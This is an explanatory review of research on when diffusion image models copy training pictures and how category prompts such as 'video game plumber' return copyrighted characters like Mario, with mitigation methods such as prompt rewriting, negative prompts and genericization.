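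Marion and Wu (2026) measured when copying starts on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. With sets of 2,048 to 16,384 pictures, the time before copying started was again proportional to the size of the set. Larger networks, with up to 201 million parameters, started copying sooner, but they also reached better picture quality before copying started. This doesn't fit well with a simple capacity account, under which extra capacity should mainly make generalization worse.

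### Patches instead of whole pictures

Kamb and Ganguli give the most precise account so far of what a network produces when it isn't copying, which neither capacity nor timing explains. Many image generators use convolutional networks, which compute the estimate for each pixel from a limited patch around it and apply the same rule everywhere. Such a network can't reach the perfect solution, which compares whole pictures, so Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best solution within these two limits. It is still an average weighted by similarity, but the stored items are now patches. Distant parts of an output can end up matching patches from different training pictures, and in some versions from different places within them.

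The simplest example has a training set of one black picture and one white one. The perfect solution can return only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the restricted solution can return any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority color of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

They then gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared individual outputs. The formula uses the training pictures directly and needs no training, except that they matched its patch size at each step to the trained networks. For the network design it matched best, the median *r*² (1 is perfect agreement) was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four standard sets of small pictures. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation the patches are only about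 five pixels wide, so one leg can form regardless of how many others there are. The match was weaker for a network with attention, which links distant parts of a picture. The formula's median there was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect whole-picture solution.

*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) extends the theory and shows that copying occurs when the information a pixel's patch carries about its source exceeds the logarithm of the number of training pictures. Singling out one picture among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one among 100,000 about 17. Large patches and weak noise make it easier to single out a picture, while a large training set makes it harder. The paper's patch formula predicted the outputs of several types of network with an *r*² of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the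 training data. The match then slowly declined, so the theory describes early training best.

Hunt and colleagues also applied the patch formula to two training sets with no pictures in common. It gave nearly the same image for both, as the trained networks did. Agreement between the two networks in the experiment with faces therefore rules out retrieval of whole pictures, but not an exemplar model that stores patches. Such a model would also give similar images for two large sets of faces, because the sets contain much the same noses and chins. Its outputs would be new combinations of familiar parts, like the students' flu viruses.

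In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) conclude that neither patch size nor the statistics of the training set alone can explain how models produce new pictures, and that a network's design has to suit the data. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 faces. The standard version, which produced realistic new faces, has three pooling layers. Each layer shrinks the picture inside the network and so widens the patch that affects a pixel. With four pooling layers the network mostly copied, and with two the faces came out badly distorted. These results fit the patch theory, but reducing the number of channels blurred the faces without changing the patch size, and treating the picture's edges differently also changed the results considerably.

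### The middle of the noise range

Copying also depends on the stage of generation. Dodson and colleagues compared a network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, which copied in 92.2 percent of its outputs, with one trained on 50,000, which never copied. They then swapped one network for the other during part of the process. Replacing the 1,000-picture network with the 50,000-picture network only at middle noise levels (σ between 0.14 and 8.4) cut copying to zero. The reverse swap raised copying to 92.2 percent. Swaps at high or low noise levels made almost no difference.

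Strong noise is harmless because, as the worked example above shows, it gives every stored item nearly the same weight. It is less obvious why weak noise is also harmless, since the perfect solution is most selective at that level. Dodson and colleagues argue that lightly noised training pictures cover only tiny regions around the originals, so training does little to determine the network's behavior elsewhere. In the middle range, the weights already favor one picture and the noisy inputs still cover large regions. Training the network less in that range reduced copying substantially without spoiling the pictures.

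Kaiser and Kollmann found a subtler effect in the same range. They measured how much better a network restores noisy training pictures than noisy unseen ones. The gap was widest at middle noise levels, and it grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets. As training went on, the network's estimates during generation also became more similar to training pictures relative to unseen ones, without becoming less similar to the unseen ones. They call this structural memorization, which can occur without any output being a copy. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) also distinguishes overfitting the training task from copying its examples, since a network can overfit and still generate new pictures. Counting copies therefore gives only a lower limit on how much the particular training pictures influence the results.

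Marion and Wu sort the explanations into limited capacity, the course of training and the design of the network, and argue that researchers don't yet understand how these interact. They think the question of why large models generally don't copy is almost settled, because copying starts so late with large training sets that developers stop training long before it. They see what the network learns up to that point as the open question. The usual quality scores can't be used to answer it, because they are nearly the same whether a model produces new pictures or copies. In their own runs, quality improved, got worse and then improved again during training, which they had not expected and can't explain.

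They are probably right about large training sets. But Levine and Weiss got both copies and new faces from the same 1,000 pictures by changing one layer, so the model's design evidently matters for small sets. An average over the training set is also weak evidence about individual pictures, and large text-to-image models reproduce some photographs.

### Where the predictions hold

The prediction that outputs lie close to stored items holds for whole pictures when the training set is small and training is long enough, but it fails when the same kind of network is trained on 100,000 faces. For patches, it may hold in both cases, at least in small convolutional networks early in training. Whether large image generators are exemplar models therefore depends partly on whether patches count as exemplars. A patch of sky or cheek is hardly a "particular instance", but a distinctive logo might fit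 inside a single patch.

These experiments don't really test repetition, because most of them show every picture the same number of times, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed duplicates on purpose. The perfect solution would return each picture in proportion to how often it occurs in the training set, without any sharpening that makes the most common pictures displace the rest. Bonnaire and colleagues' finding about repetition is about repeated passes through the full set, so it doesn't show that extra copies of one picture are harmless.

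The evidence on narrow cues is better. Kaiser and Kollmann note that for a model that takes a prompt or a class label, the perfect solution averages only over training pictures that satisfy the condition. When they retrained a network on the same CIFAR-10 pictures divided into more and more classes, the gap between training pictures and unseen ones widened. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) gives each picture its own informative cue, an 8 × 8 input. A cue from the training set returned its own training picture, while a new cue returned pictures that were new but nearly identical to one another. An exemplar model predicts the first result. The second fits neither theory well, because no picture was stored for that cue and a sampler should have varied whatever the cue left open.

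A network that copies a picture necessarily reproduces all of its accidental features together, including any that nobody requested. In a patchwork, each of these features comes from a different source, so an odd collar may appear without the face it came with. Most of these networks take no prompt, however, so the distinction between requested and unrequested details hardly applies to them.

None of the experiments excluded a network's first choice. The formula predicts that if we delete the 9 from the worked example, the estimate at σ = 1 changes from 9 to 3, the next nearest stored number. We can't delete a picture from a trained network as easily, because its weights don't keep the pictures in separate places.

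The result on narrow cues is the most relevant to category requests. A training set may be very large and still contain only a few pictures that fit a particular prompt, or many that all show the same individual. The effective training set for that prompt is then small, and the model could copy from it, as happened with training sets of 100 faces.

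## Photographs that Stable Diffusion reproduced

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues found in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, produced objects and backgrounds that looked identical to ones in its training set. It did so despite learning from at least 160 million captioned pictures, while the face networks had stopped copying at 100,000. Copying in the researchers' own small models also became rarer as the training set grew, and they couldn't detect any in a model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection that is still far smaller than Stable Diffusion's training set.

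### About a hundred copies from 175 million images

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues looked for copies of whole pictures. They suspected that copies come mostly from repeated pictures, so they searched the training set for near-duplicates and used the captions of the 350,000 most repeated pictures as prompts. The model generated 500 images for each caption, or 175 million images in all. When at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical despite different starting noise, the team treated them as probable copies, and it compared the strongest candidates with the training set.

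Stable Diffusion reproduced 94 training images closely enough to count as copies under a strict measure of pixel distance, and 13 more copies were identified by eye. More than half of the copies showed a recognizable person, and most of the others were products, logos or posters.

Most of the copied pictures occurred at least 100 times in the training data, which is still only about one in a million training examples. This probably overstates the role of repetition, because the team searched among repeated pictures. Repetition is not enough by itself, since only about a hundred of the 350,000 captions returned a copy. It is also not always necessary. The team tried the 500 most unusual pictures in the training set of Imagen, a larger model from Google, and recovered three that occurred there only once. The same approach recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion's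 training set.

### Captions as keys

In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) argue that captions affect copying about as much as repetition does. They found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical pictures in the training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied pictures from some of these groups, but only those whose captions were also similar.

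Somepalli and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on photographs from ten classes, using four kinds of caption in separate versions: "An image" for every photograph, the name of the class, a description written by a captioning program, or six random tokens. When prompted with their own training captions, the "An image" model copied least and the model trained on full descriptions copied most. The random captions were also unique to each picture but led to less copying than the descriptions. The researchers compare specific captions to keys that retrieve particular pictures from memory, and to work well as a key, a caption apparently has to be related to the picture as well as unique.

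An exemplar model predicts much of this, since narrower cues should return one individual. The effect of repetition is harder to explain. Somepalli and colleagues measured copying by the similarity between each output and its closest training picture, where a score above 0.5 usually means at least a partial copy. They report the score that the most similar 5 percent of outputs exceed. For a model trained on 10,000 pictures from the web, it was 0.64. Showing some pictures five times as often with the same caption raised it to 0.66. Varying the captions on the extra appearances lowered it to 0.58, below the score without repetition. Giving every picture 20 additional captions, without repeating any picture more than the others, reduced it from 0.64 to 0.42.

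A perfect solution to the training task would return the same picture for any caption that belongs only to that picture, however many such captions there were. A likely explanation for the difference is that a real network must be trained on the same pair of caption and picture many times before it can reproduce the picture, and varied captions divide those repetitions among many pairs.

Two other studies also link copying to the text. In *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), rewriting the training captions in more general terms lowered a similar copying score from 0.66 to 0.45, with almost no change in picture quality. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) reports that training a text-to-image model on deliberately noisy pictures hardly reduced copying unless the researchers also weakened the model's dependence on the text.

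### How guidance leads to a copy

Guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt, helps one picture to displace the rest. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced the usual method, and according to *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted it. During training, the program omits some captions at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation, the program combines the two predictions:

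$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here ε∅ is the noise predicted without the prompt, ε*ₚ* is the noise predicted with it, and *s* is the strength of the guidance. At *s* = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at *s* = 1 the program uses ε*ₚ* unchanged. Larger values move the result past ε*ₚ*, further from ε∅. The two estimates of the clean picture combine in the same way.

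The stored numbers 0, 3 and 9 can illustrate what this does. Suppose they are equally common overall, but of the items with a certain caption, 70 percent are 9, 20 percent are 3 and 10 percent are 0. At *s* = 1, a perfect model would return 9 for this caption 70 percent of the time. When the noise is very strong, the estimate is 4 without the caption and 6.9 with it. At *s* = 7.5, the guided estimate is

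$$4+7.5\times(6.9-4)=25.75$$

The next input therefore moves far beyond 9. The nearest stored number is still 9, so both estimates approach it as the noise weakens. Their difference shrinks to zero, guidance no longer has an effect, and the model returns 9 nearly every time. Like the sharpening exponent β in retrieval from memory, guidance in this example turns 70 percent of the weight into almost all of the outputs.

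Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, derive the first step for a caption that the model has memorized together with its picture *x*\*. The estimate with the caption is already close to *x*\*, even though the input is pure noise. The estimate without it is close to μ, the average of the training pictures, so the guided estimate is about

$$\mu+s\,(x^*-\mu)$$

This exaggerates the differences between the stored picture and the average. The result becomes part of the network's next input for both predictions, so even the prediction without the prompt gradually moves toward the stored picture.

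The proof assumes perfect predictions, but measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 agree with it. Kim and colleagues tested 446 captions from an existing list of suspected copies, with guidance at 7.5. The model produced a copy in at least one of 20 tries for 135 of the captions, and its first estimate was already closer to the training picture for those captions than for the rest.

Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, showed that whether a copy appears can depend on when guidance is switched on. They describe an attraction basin, a region of noisy pictures from which guided generation nearly always ends at the same training picture. The basin is wide at the start of generation and narrows as the noise decreases. In one example, they used a headline about a musician's radio show as the prompt and left guidance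 off at first. Generation counted down from 1,000 to 0 in steps of 20. Switching guidance on at 779 produced the memorized picture, but switching it on one step later, at 759, produced a new one.

"Basin" mainly names what they observed, since they define the region by where generation ends. The derivation by Kim and colleagues goes further toward explaining the pull. But the experiment shows that the model could produce pictures other than the stored one, even for a cue as narrow as that headline. New pictures made with delayed guidance generally still matched their prompts, unless guidance started so late that the prompt had little influence.

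Delaying guidance doesn't always prevent copying. Jain and colleagues tried it on 500 captions associated with copying, and also reversed the direction of guidance in the early steps. The average similarity to training pictures fell from 0.55 to 0.26, but the most similar 5 percent of outputs still scored above 0.87, compared with 0.93 before, so the model still copied some pictures.

### Removing duplicates is only a partial remedy

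In a small test, Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. This modestly reduced the number of training pictures they could recover, from 1,280 to 986.

Removing duplicates from the training data seems to have a much greater effect in large models. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found 71 exact copies of training images from the first version of Stable Diffusion and only 4 from the second, whose developers had removed duplicates before training. DeepFloyd IF, which also had a deduplicated training set, and Midjourney v4 produced 2 each. But Webster tested these two only with prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion, so they may have memorized other images that the test missed.

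Removing duplicates helped less with what Webster calls template copies, which fell from 45 to 21 between the two versions of Stable Diffusion. A template copy reproduces a training picture except in one region. For example, online shops post the same photograph of a room with many different carpets, and the model reproduces the room but varies the carpet. Software that compares whole pictures can miss such duplicates. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) instead looks for the parts of a picture where the possible outputs hardly vary. Template copies fall between exemplars and samples, since the model has learned both what a group of pictures has in common and where they differ.

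The second version of Stable Diffusion may copy less for another reason. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, studied how version 1.4 converts a prompt into a list of 77 vectors. The vector for a marker after the last word summarizes the entire prompt. If the prompt is short, the program fills the empty places by repeating this marker. All the captions previously reported to return copies had fewer than 40 tokens, so the model received more than 30 near-duplicates of the summary. Blanking the vectors of the individual words left the copied pictures much the same, but blanking those of the marker and its repetitions ruined them.

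Version 2.1 fills the empty places differently, and Kim and No think this largely explains why exact copies became so rare. Its developers had also changed the training data, so comparing the versions can't show how much each change contributed. The finding also suggests that the captions behind the known copies were specific rather than especially long.

Deleting a picture that a model has already memorized is difficult. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) examined two methods that remove the weights thought to store a picture. Afterward, the original captions returned few copies or none, but other inputs, lists of numbers that the researchers had optimized for the purpose, still retrieved most of the pictures. A user typing words is unlikely to produce one of these inputs by chance. The inputs that retrieved one particular picture varied widely and activated the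 network in different ways, so there was no single set of weights to remove. This complicates the comparison of captions to keys, because a great many inputs can apparently retrieve the same picture. Further training of the whole model removed pictures much more effectively.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kowalczuk and colleagues explain that it is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts. Kim and No note that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which are both newer. Models trained on cleaner data plausibly produce fewer exact copies, but there is little evidence for current models.

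### How often a prompt returns a copy

About a hundred copies from 175 million images sounds negligible. The rate depends heavily on which prompts are in the count, though, as these results show:

| Prompts | Model | Share that returned a copy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of the 350,000 most repeated pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | about 0.03% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Captions of the 1,000 most repeated pictures | Imagen | 2.3% | Nasr and colleagues |
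| 100,000 prompts written by users | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | about 1.2%, by a looser standard | Somepalli and colleagues |
| Captions already known to return exact copies | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98% within ten tries | Kowalczuk and colleagues |

Nasr and colleagues conclude from the first two figures that Imagen copies far more than Stable Diffusion. That may be true, but they tested Imagen only on the very top of the list, and a shorter list would probably have raised Stable Diffusion's rate too.

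The figure for users' prompts is the most relevant to ordinary use. Somepalli and colleagues compared each output with about 40 percent of the training data and counted any similarity score above 0.5 as a match. Some matches were false alarms, such as pictures with a plain texture, but they must also have missed copies of pictures in the other 60 percent, and they think the true rate is higher. Even at 1 percent, a service that produced a million images a day would return 10,000 copies or partial copies daily.

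None of these studies measured category requests separately. A caption taken from the training data belongs to a particular picture, so it is hardly a category request. A short prompt can also be specific. Nasr and colleagues obtained a copy with just the name "Ann Graham Lotz", which specifies who should appear. When they asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a new picture of him, which their definition of copying excludes.

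The nearest thing to a test is the experiment with ten classes, where prompts that only named the class led to less copying than full descriptions. Jain and colleagues found that after similar training on those classes, 95 percent of a model's outputs scored below 0.37, well under the usual threshold for a copy. With 10,000 captioned pictures from the web, 95 percent scored below 0.65. The two sets differ in other ways, and Somepalli and colleagues found that models copy simple pictures more readily, so the captions may not explain the whole gap. Still, a plain request for a dog or a church probably returns a copy less often than the average user prompt.

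Narrower categories are riskier because few training pictures may fit them. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that a model can copy in one region of its data and generalize in another, depending on how densely the training pictures cover each region. On CIFAR-10, the model memorized the more varied classes more strongly because their pictures were spread more thinly. By the same reasoning, a category with millions of similar photographs should be fairly safe.

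At least one match came from something close to a category request. A user asked for a flower made of fire on a black background, in the style of a particular artist. The output matched a training picture whose caption mentioned colorful orchids and a different artist. The prompt and the caption had almost nothing in common, so the user could not have known from the words alone that the flower was a copy.

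## A request for a video game plumber returns Mario

Because a search for copied photographs would miss a new picture of Mario, He and colleagues looked for recognizable characters instead. They were most interested in prompts that leave out the character's name. When descriptive words alone produce a known character, as "videogame" and "plumber" produce Mario, they call it indirect anchoring.

Their 50 characters came from 18 studios and subsidiaries and included Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Winnie-the-Pooh. They tested five image generators (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and DALL·E 3) and one video generator, VideoFusion. Most of the detailed results are for Playground v2.5, which made the best pictures.

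Their detector, GPT-4V, was 82.5 percent accurate on 200 pictures that six of the researchers had labeled, and 80 percent accurate on 50 other characters. Oddly, its accuracy fell to 69 percent when the question named the character to look for. Errors of this size probably don't change which prompts work best, but they make every percentage below approximate.

### From a few words to one character

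Playground v2.5 generated about 60 percent of the characters when the prompt was just the character's name. Luxi He and colleagues then had GPT-4 describe each character's appearance in about 60 words without the name. When prompted with these descriptions, Playground generated about 48 percent.

They also had GPT-4 list 50 keywords for each character and tried several ways of picking the best ones. The most successful was to rank keywords by how often they appeared with the character's name in the captions of LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images. The top five keywords did almost as well as the full description, and the top twenty did better. The choice of words can matter more than their number. In a separate set of runs, five caption keywords returned about 20 of the 50 characters, while a curated set of ten returned only 14.

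Counting the same keywords in collections of plain text usually worked less well. He et al. think this is because developers more often train image models on LAION. A simpler reason may also be that captions come with pictures. When "plumber" occurs in a caption with Mario's name, the model trains on that word and Mario's appearance together. An article about Nintendo's history could use both words without linking either to how he looks.

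This would also explain how two ordinary words can be enough. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that one training picture in 10,000 shows Mario. The words "video game" occur in the captions of 30 percent of those pictures and 0.3 percent of the rest, and "plumber" occurs in 5 percent and 0.05 percent. If *M* means that the picture shows Mario, *v* and *p* stand for the two cues, and the cues occur independently within each group, then

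$$P(M\mid v,p)=\frac{P(M)\,P(v\mid M)\,P(p\mid M)}{P(M)\,P(v\mid M)\,P(p\mid M)+P(\bar M)\,P(v\mid\bar M)\,P(p\mid\bar M)}$$

With either cue alone, only 1 percent of the matching pictures show Mario. With both cues, 50 percent do, and a third cue of the same strength would raise the share to 99 percent. None of the words is specific to Mario, but very few other pictures match all of them. When most of the matching pictures show Mario, guidance can make nearly all of the outputs show him too.

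When He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each character's name, the model drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and when they replaced three letters, it drew 1. Adding unrelated words such as "dancing" made little difference. A misspelled name probably breaks into different tokens that rarely or never appeared with the character in the training data. A description doesn't depend on any one word in this way, because several of its words point to the same character.

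### How many pictures a model needs

A model can draw a character only if that character appeared often enough in its training data. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma et al., 2024) estimates how often is enough for human faces and art styles. Training the same model many times with different numbers of pictures of one person would measure this directly, but it costs far too much, so the paper compares people who already appeared in the training data at different frequencies.

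For each person, the researchers searched the captions for the name and used face recognition to discard pictures that didn't show the person. On average, only about 60 percent of pictures whose captions mentioned a subject showed it. They then generated 1,000 pictures with the person's name in the prompt and measured how closely the faces matched those in the training pictures. The similarity was close to zero for people with few training pictures. They define the imitation threshold as the number of training pictures at which the average similarity first changes sharply.

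For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the threshold was 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians. Estimates across four models ranged from 200 to 700 pictures, depending on the model and subject. When 15 people rated a sample of the celebrity pictures, their judgements matched the threshold 82.5 percent of the time. The change may be more gradual than the word "threshold" suggests, since similarity was highest for the people with the most pictures.

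The exceptions help show which pictures a model can learn from. The model could draw the actor Thandiwe Newton even though that name matched only 172 pictures. Another 12,177 pictures used the spelling "Thandie Newton". The model drew Cacee Cobb poorly despite 706 pictures, only 6 of which showed her alone. A model presumably has trouble linking a name to a face when a picture shows several faces. The politicians were alone in their pictures about twice as often as the celebrities, and Verma and colleagues suggest that this is why the politicians' threshold was lower.

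All of these prompts named the person. A few hundred pictures may be enough for a model to draw a politician by name, but a request for "a politician" won't necessarily return that person, because thousands of others also fit. A model seems able to draw an individual once it has been trained on enough pictures of them, but whether a category request returns them should depend on their share of the pictures that fit the request. Mario's share of the pictures of video game plumbers must be enormous.

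A model can learn to draw a character from pictures that didn't come from the studio that owns it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse them. It draws a recognizable Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader when the prompt names them. The paper includes examples of these characters from the training set, so people had evidently photographed them, perhaps as costumes or toys.

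### Image models in 2026

He and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. The best check on newer models is *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), by Hoag, Modas and colleagues. In March 2026 they tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana, with 1,809 prompts covering 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Prompts that named the subject returned something recognizable about half the time, and prompts that only described it did so 27 to 28 percent of the time. The rate was almost the same whether the description was 30 words, 60 words or a list of keywords.

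The gap between named and unnamed prompts would probably be wider if the commercial services answered every request. The three strictest services refused about 80 percent of named prompts, while the models on average refused only 7 to 8 percent of unnamed ones. A name filter doesn't help much when the user has no specific character in mind and so never types a name.

These rates are less reliable than those of He and colleagues. The detector, an open model called Qwen3-VL, was right on only 68 percent of the team's test pictures and tended to report known subjects where there were none. It also counted any recognizable subject, even if a description of one superhero produced another. Popular subjects came back 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, as an exemplar model predicts for repeated items, but Hoag and colleagues warn that the detector probably recognizes famous subjects more easily.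 Indirect anchoring clearly still occurs in recent models, but it is hard to tell how much it has declined because the two studies used different subjects and detectors.

### Is Mario simply the right answer?

Mario and his brother Luigi are almost the only famous video game plumbers. Nearly everybody asked to name one would say Mario, so it seems unfair to blame a model for drawing him.

A person who asks for a picture of a video game plumber may be designing a game and need a plumber for it, though Mario would be the right answer to a quiz question. Any plumber could fit the description, including a woman in green waders with a plunger. He et al. point to this mismatch between a general prompt and a specific picture.

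The objection is more serious when the plumber is used as evidence for exemplar models. If nearly every training picture of a video game plumber shows Mario, a model would return Mario whether it retrieved one of those pictures, averaged them, or drew a new member from their distribution. The unrequested details don't distinguish these theories either. Mario's cap with his initial on it would normally suggest a stored individual, but most examples in this category share that cap because Mario is its only common member.

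Most of the other prompts in these studies have the same weakness. GPT-4 wrote each description to fit a particular character, and the studies tested whether the image model could recover that character. An archaeologist with a hat and a bullwhip likewise hardly fits anyone but Indiana Jones. The 48 percent figure therefore measures how often a model recovers a character from that character's own description, not how often ordinary category requests return known characters.

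Vaguer prompts are a slightly better test of what happens when someone asks only for a category. Wang and Haverals, in *Prompt-Character Divergence*, wrote or collected 20 prompts for each of ten characters and had three people judge the pictures. They measured how close each prompt was to the character's name using a text encoder, a program that represents the meaning of text as numbers. Based on the counts they report, DeepFloyd IF produced the character in 44 percent of pictures from the vaguer half of the prompts and 54 percent from the more explicit half. The difference is surprisingly small, but one of the "vague" prompts was "blue hedgehog running", which is short but still identifies Sonic.

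The differences between characters are harder to reconcile with the objection that characters come back mainly because nobody else fits the description. Batman and Spider-Man appeared in 76.7 percent of the pictures meant to test them, compared with 20 to 22 percent for Pikachu and Tinkerbell. If the objection were right, Pikachu should appear more often than Batman, since many other characters are masked men in capes. The number of training pictures didn't explain the difference either. Wang and Haverals suggest that models overproduce certain visual types, such as superheroes. But there were only about 60 pictures per character, and the prompts for Batman may have been better.

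Celebrities provide some counterevidence, since models returned them far less often than any other kind of subject in the tests by Hoag and colleagues. One description of the actor Daniel Craig mentioned a tall, lean man with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which would fit dozens of actors. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that such generic descriptions could explain the low rate, although developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces.

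Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, varied how much of Mario a prompt described. They began with "a mustachioed character" and added details such as a plump build and blue overalls, up to a full description of him. Stable Diffusion XL's pictures shared more features with Mario as the prompt became more specific. An exemplar model predicts that narrower cues will have this effect, but the added words also named Mario's features, so any model that follows instructions would have shown the same trend.

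### A superhero battle

A category with many famous members, such as superheroes, would be a better test. The most prominent superhero example comes from a lawsuit.

In a complaint against the image service Midjourney, Warner Bros. Discovery (2025) alleges that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" returned pictures of Superman, Batman and Flash. The studio owns all three and accuses Midjourney of training on illegal copies of its works. Most of the other prompts in the complaint name a character.

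If the allegation is accurate, it is better evidence than the plumber example that the model stores individuals. An average superhero would be a muscular figure in a cape with no particular emblem, and a sampler could give one hero's mask to another. We would expect a memory that stores heroes separately to return complete, recognizable ones. Three of them reportedly came back. No superhero dominates the category as Mario dominates plumbers, and the prompt called for more than one.

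The example is limited as an experiment because lawyers chose it to win a case, and the complaint doesn't give the number of attempts or how many pictures showed only unknown heroes. "Classic comic book" could also reasonably be read as a request for existing heroes. A fair test would run a plainer prompt hundreds of times and count the known and unknown heroes. None of the studies discussed here did that.

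Disney filed a complaint in a federal court in California in 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed with a similar one there in September. Hoag and colleagues listed Disney's case as still in litigation in July 2026. In China, according to He and colleagues, a court has already held an image service liable for generating the character Ultraman.

Warner Bros. Discovery describes each output as if Midjourney had looked up stored data about the character and reproduced it. An exemplar model works much like that, but the description comes from one party to a lawsuit, and a network's weights don't store pictures in separate places.

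### Getting a different plumber

He and colleagues tried two ways to keep known characters out of the pictures. One was to have GPT-4 rewrite the prompt before the image model received it, using instructions modeled on those for DALL·E 3. The other was a negative prompt, which tells the image model what to leave out. The table shows how many of the 50 characters, on average, GPT-4V detected in pictures by Playground v2.5.

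| Prompt | Nothing excluded | Character's name excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 30 | 24 |
| Name, rewritten by GPT-4 | 14 | 8 |
| 60-word description | 21 | 10 |
| 5 caption keywords | 20 | 12 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28 | 21 |
| 50 curated keywords | 30 | 16 |

With prompt rewriting alone, the model still generated 14 characters, perhaps because the rewritten prompts still described them. In one prompt, GPT-4 replaced the name "Mario" with a description of a middle-aged man of Italian descent who has a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Rewritten prompts that failed to block the character contained more of the top caption keywords on average than those that worked.

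Combining the rewritten prompt with a longer list of exclusions (the character's name plus ten keywords) reduced the count to about 4. On Stable Diffusion XL, it reduced the count from 33 to fewer than 2. But these tests began with the character's name, so the name to exclude was already available. With a category request, the system would first have to identify which character the model was likely to draw. A language model could tell descriptions of copyrighted characters from ordinary prompts about 95 percent of the time, which is promising, but naming the right character is a slightly different task.

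He and colleagues also checked whether the pictures still showed the kind of thing users had requested. A second model estimated the probability that the answer to a question such as "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?" was yes. The average score was 0.75 for the original prompts and 0.81 after rewriting and exclusions, so the pictures still fit the requests. The score alone could not show that most of the original pictures were of existing characters, because Mickey Mouse also counts as a cartoon mouse.

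An exemplar model predicts that excluding the first choice will return the next strongest individual. He and colleagues didn't count what appeared in Mario's place, so their results can't confirm this. A negative prompt is also an imperfect way to test it. In the guidance formula, it replaces the prediction without a prompt with ε*ₙ*, the prediction for the excluded text:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_n+s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_n)$$

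In the earlier example with the stored numbers 0, 3 and 9, the estimate for the prompt was 6.9 when the noise was very strong. Suppose that the excluded text belongs to 9 in 90 percent of cases and to 0 and 3 in 5 percent each, which gives an estimate of 8.25. At *s* = 7.5, the guided estimate is 8.25 − 7.5 × 1.35, or about −1.9. Generation therefore starts by moving away from 9, toward a point beyond both 3 and 0. The exclusion pushes the estimate away from 9 but doesn't remove 9 from memory and select the runner-up, so the replacement could be something other than the runner-up.

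Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, tested whether asking for originality reduces infringement, using the same 50 characters and human judges. Their prompts named a character but asked for an entirely original creation with inventive shapes and different colors. This reduced the share of infringing pictures by 85 percent on Stable Diffusion 2, but by only 8 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and about 10 percent on PixArt.

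Sarna and colleagues suspect that the larger models have memorized more. It is also possible that the older model missed the name among so many other words. On the two newer models, the instruction helped much more when the researchers also excluded the character's name. Even with both measures, PixArt still produced Groot, the walking tree from Marvel's films, and Pikachu remained recognizable in new clothes and partly new colors.

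The method that Chiba-Okabe and Su propose, genericization, doesn't require anyone to know which character to avoid. The system makes *n* pictures for the same prompt and gives each picture *y*ᵢ a score for originality, which is its average distance *d* from the others:

$$O(y_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

The user receives the picture with the lowest score. If most of the pictures show different men with mustaches and one shows Mario, his unusual combination of features should give that picture a high score and rule it out.

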